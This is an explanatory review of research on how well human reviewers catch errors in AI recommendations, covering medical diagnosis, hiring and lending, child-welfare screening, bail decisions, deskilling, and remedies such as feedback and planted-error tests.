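Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors notice when an AI system starts to fail. Forty-eight participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that 90% were right in the first ten recordings, 60% in the next ten, 50% in the third ten and none in the last ten. In the last ten recordings, the sound and the picture on the screen also came from different recordings, as a further sign that something was wrong.

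Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked about changes.

In the first block, review made matters worse. The AI alone would have scored 90%, with one error in ten recordings, while participants averaged about 1.9 errors each. If they always corrected the AI's error, they must have rejected 21% of its correct recommendations. If they never corrected it, they must still have rejected about 10%.

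Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so the 58% accuracy means that participants corrected 58% of the errors. Since there were only two possible answers, they would have corrected about half by guessing at random.

Half of the participants classified each recording before they saw the recommendation, and could then change their answer. The researchers had hoped that forming a view first would help people resist bad advice, but it did not. In the last block, these participants were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group, chance could explain a gap this large in a single block, so the experiment gives little reason to think that forming a view first does harm.

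That group's first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the start, but from the second block onwards their final answers were worse than their first ones because they were giving up correct answers for wrong ones. Their confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

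The task was artificial. Participants could not examine a patient or look at other measurements, and real systems seldom go from 90% to 0% within an hour. A doctor at a bedside would have more information, but would also be busier.

Experience helps somewhat. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The last column of the table applies the review formula to those 40, assuming the measured accuracies hold for them.

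| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Error rate after review (30% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

Only the most experienced group would have improved on the suggestions, and by very little. Even they corrected fewer than half of the errors.

Studies of other tasks have found similar effects. According to *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020), experienced physicians in a 2004 study of mammograms failed to overrule 33% to 48% of the wrong advice they received. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed correctly 62.5% of the time when the software's suggestion was right and 40% when it was wrong. Reviewers in these experiments let through a third or more of the wrong advice, and sometimes most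 of it. The share of errors that people correct depends heavily on how obvious the errors are, so none of these figures is a universal catch rate.

### Overseers and discriminatory advice

European law relies on human oversight partly to prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether it does so in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game in which players could repay a loan or keep the money. They then trained models to predict from personal details who would do well, including a "generic" model that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, and a "fair" model that did not use those details.

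The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. One group decided alone, one had advice from the fair model, and one had advice from the generic model. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose did well. Those advised by the generic model knew that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

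Professionals who used the generic model followed it as readily as others followed the fair model. Without AI, the professionals had favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians.

Yet nobody followed either model closely. When one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore see this as *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to follow a program's advice, rather than automation bias. Both results can be true, because advice that changes only a few decisions in a hundred will still shift the average if it always changes them in the same direction. A bank could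 detect such a shift by counting thousands of decisions, but an individual overseer would hardly notice it in 12.

In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. This is unsurprising because the experiment gave them a financial reason to pick the best performer and no rule about discrimination.

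### People and AI compared with either alone

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, which is very close to human review.

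The results are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was concentrated in tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, such as diagnoses. In tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the combination seemed to do slightly better than either alone, although chance could explain this.

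The result depended most on whether the people or the AI were more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Cabrera and colleagues had found both patterns using the same kind of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time in each task.

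| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. Participants judging hotel reviews were barely better than chance, so they had little basis for deciding when to disagree with the AI.

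These experiments were old by 2026, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that those from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall loss. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, covering 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had been in the first. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The loss looks larger than before, but the confidence intervals overlap and the tasks were different, so the results don't show that teamwork has deteriorated.

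AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for this update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The figure for losses comes from just the 171 results, out of 1,955, for which someone had tested the AI alone. Still, the two analyses had much the same findings despite using different methods and studies. An organisation that compares reviewed decisions only with unaided human decisions will probably find an improvement, but may never learn that the software alone would have done better.

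### Reviewers at work

Some of the most encouraging field evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, a program there has given each call a risk score from 1 to 20, and staff decide whether to investigate. The highest scores carry a "mandatory" label, which staff can override only with a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong data into the program, so staff had seen scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

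When staff saw a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. They could not see the true score, so they must have recognised the danger from other information. Later visits to families in that range supported their judgement, as social workers opened a case for more than half of those with an underestimated score and for 15% of the rest.

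Staff did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory and 57% of those given that label by mistake, so they overrode 43% of the wrong labels, even though they needed permission to do so. In the middle of the scale, overestimated scores made little visible difference to what staff did.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think several conditions helped. Staff had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct information when the program's inputs were wrong. They had also learned the job before the program existed. The study cannot separate the effects of these conditions. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones, so the study does not show what would have happened with a more serious fault.

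Judges deciding on bail can override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, and their decisions were also fairer.

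The hotline staff were using a program with faulty data, and they could look up the correct data. The judges' program, by contrast, was working as intended, so they could improve on it only if they knew something relevant that it did not use and gave that information the right weight. Judges also learn little from their mistakes, because nobody can observe whether a defendant they kept in jail would have committed a crime if released.

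In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a reviewer had stopped a harmful code change. This shows that reviewers can stop serious errors, but calculating how often they do would require knowing how many harmful changes other reviewers approved.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as the radiologists did. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system has not prompted them, as on the quiet night. Both reduce h, the share of errors that reviewers correct. Algorithm aversion makes people reject good advice, often after they have seen the program fail, and so increases f. Attempts to reduce one problem may worsen the other, since a hospital that constantly warns its staff about bad advice may teach them to distrust good advice too.

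A better system can make automation bias worse. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that people have less reason to try as the AI improves, and concludes that people and AI together may sometimes perform best when the AI is weaker. A hospital that installs a better alarm should therefore expect its staff to catch a smaller share of the alarm's errors.

*Approval fatigue* is the habit of approving requests automatically, which develops when nearly all of them deserve approval. Suppose that someone approves 200 actions by an AI agent each day and one in 1,000 is harmful (illustrative numbers). A harmful action comes up about once a week, and by then the approver has learned from about a thousand harmless requests that reading them changes nothing. Someone who ends up approving everything has an h of 0 and an f of 0, so the error rate after review remains e. This person adds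 no errors, and in the first example would do slightly less damage than an attentive reviewer. But managers may count the approvals as a safeguard and allow the agent to do riskier work as a result.

Reviewers can also lose the skill they need. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), when computers were taking over the control of factories and power stations. She wrote that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but still leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People find it very hard to watch closely when almost nothing happens, and their skills fade without practice. When they do have to take over, something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than the ordinary work required. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most investment in operator training.

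Doctors use AI to point out polyps on the screen during colonoscopies, and an analysis of 43 trials found that this helps them find more, according to Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examines how the same doctors perform without AI after they have started using it. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in Poland in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

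A drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance in samples of this size. But the study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of it. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, and the doctors may instead have become less attentive without the marks they were used to. Lost skill or reduced attention would be a concern for any hospital that plans to rely on its staff when the software is down.

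### The case against relying on oversight

BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Ben Green, who studies technology policy, argued against relying on human review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. Green also argued that promising a human check makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and then shift responsibility for the harm to the employee who signed off.

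Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then examine and reject that justification.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) extends the criticism to the phrase "human in the loop" and compares it to the environmental claims companies make to look good. The paper recommends asking what effect the human is supposed to have and whether anyone has evidence of that effect.

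Gaube and colleagues agree that oversight can fail easily and that, when badly designed, it makes people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. But they think it can work if an organisation chooses and trains suitable people, gives them enough time and clear duties, and builds software that helps them see errors. The Allegheny hotline is the best evidence for this view, because its staff had several of these advantages and resisted many wrong scores. However, nobody has shown in a controlled trial that these conditions turn poor reviewers into good ones.

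Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An agency could measure that before adopting an algorithm, as Green demands, so the two positions are closer than they look. Green and Gaube's team differ mainly on what to assume until someone has measured it. Green has the better case here, because reviewers performed poorly by default in most of the experiments.

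Conditions outside the workplace can also affect reviewers. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research finding that doctors who disagree with AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A hospital can tell its physicians to trust their own judgement, but they may still follow the software if a court would hold disagreement against them.

A third option is to stop relying on a review of every case. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Nicholson Price for developers to test medical AI with minimal oversight by clinicians, and for experts to check random samples once it is in use. This would suit places that have too few clinicians to review anything. It would also show how well the AI performs by itself, a figure that most of the studies in the 2026 analysis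 lacked. But random samples are unlikely to include rare errors, and a later audit can't help a patient whom one has already harmed.

### What helps reviewers

*Independent information* has the best support from real work. The hotline staff could check a score against the call and the records, but the doctors in the heart-sound experiment had only the recording that the AI had also assessed. This may be why forming a view first did not help the doctors, who abandoned it when the AI disagreed. A nurse who looks at an infant's breathing and skin colour has evidence that the sepsis model never receives. The ward should therefore have nurses record these signs whether or not an alarm sounds.

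Explaining the AI's output does little to help reviewers catch its errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which advice from a deliberately biased model reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. When the model also explained its advice, their accuracy was 63.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An explanation comes from the same model as the error, so it may only make the error look more reasonable.

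The evidence for limiting reviewers' workload is indirect. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists high workload, complex tasks and lack of time among the conditions that make automation bias more likely. A limit also forces an organisation to choose which outputs to review, and that choice can matter as much as the extra time for each review. Suppose, for illustration, that a system produces 200 outputs a day, ten of them wrong, and that reviewers introduce errors into 3% of the correct outputs they see. If they rush through all 200 and correct 30% of the errors, they remove three errors and add 5.7, leaving 12.7. If they review only the 100 riskiest outputs, which contain eight of the errors, and have time to correct 60% of them, they remove 4.8 and add 2.8, leaving 8.0. The gain disappears if nobody can tell which outputs are risky.

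There is little evidence that training helps reviewers catch errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which physicians could consult a language model. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, all 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on how such models work and how to spot their errors. Half then received correct suggestions for six cases, while the others received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of them. The newsletter reports that the physicians still followed confident but wrong advice despite their training. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

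People may learn more from finding out whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the studies from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten of the 74 had told participants the correct answer after each case. When the AI explained its advice but participants didn't get this feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), though the estimate is uncertain. No study had varied feedback within one experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the results.

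Evidence also suggests that feedback is not enough. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, conclude that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports an experiment in which people did not learn over several rounds to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. On the sepsis ward, feedback would be slower and less complete than in any of these experiments.

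Public pressure does not seem to make people better at using advice either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. The judges soon returned to their earlier behavior, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

An organisation can test any of these remedies with *planted errors*. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, proposes mixing known errors into the cases that reviewers see and counting how many they catch. Airport security services similarly insert images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. Neely offers the idea as an opinion, not a trial result, but it measures h directly. Ordinary records of overrides cannot do this because they leave out the errors that everyone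 missed.

The test needs large samples. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for h runs from about 60% to 78%. The organisation also has to measure f by checking how many outputs in a sample of correct ones the reviewers changed. If they spoiled 9 of 300, the estimate is 3%, with an interval from about 1.6% to 5.6%. For a system that errs in 5% of cases and reviewers who catch 70% of the errors, review starts to do harm when f exceeds 3.7%. The interval for f includes that value, so even a test of this size would not show whether review was helping.

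Planted errors must also resemble real ones, because reviewers may catch every absurd value and still miss a plausible score that is slightly too low. Reviewers may also become more alert because errors are more common, in which case the measured catch rate holds only as long as the planting continues. That could be a reason to continue it permanently. A planted error must never reach anyone it could hurt. A bank can remove a false loan refusal before the letter goes out, but a ward cannot give a real infant a false score, so it would have to run drills with simulated infants.
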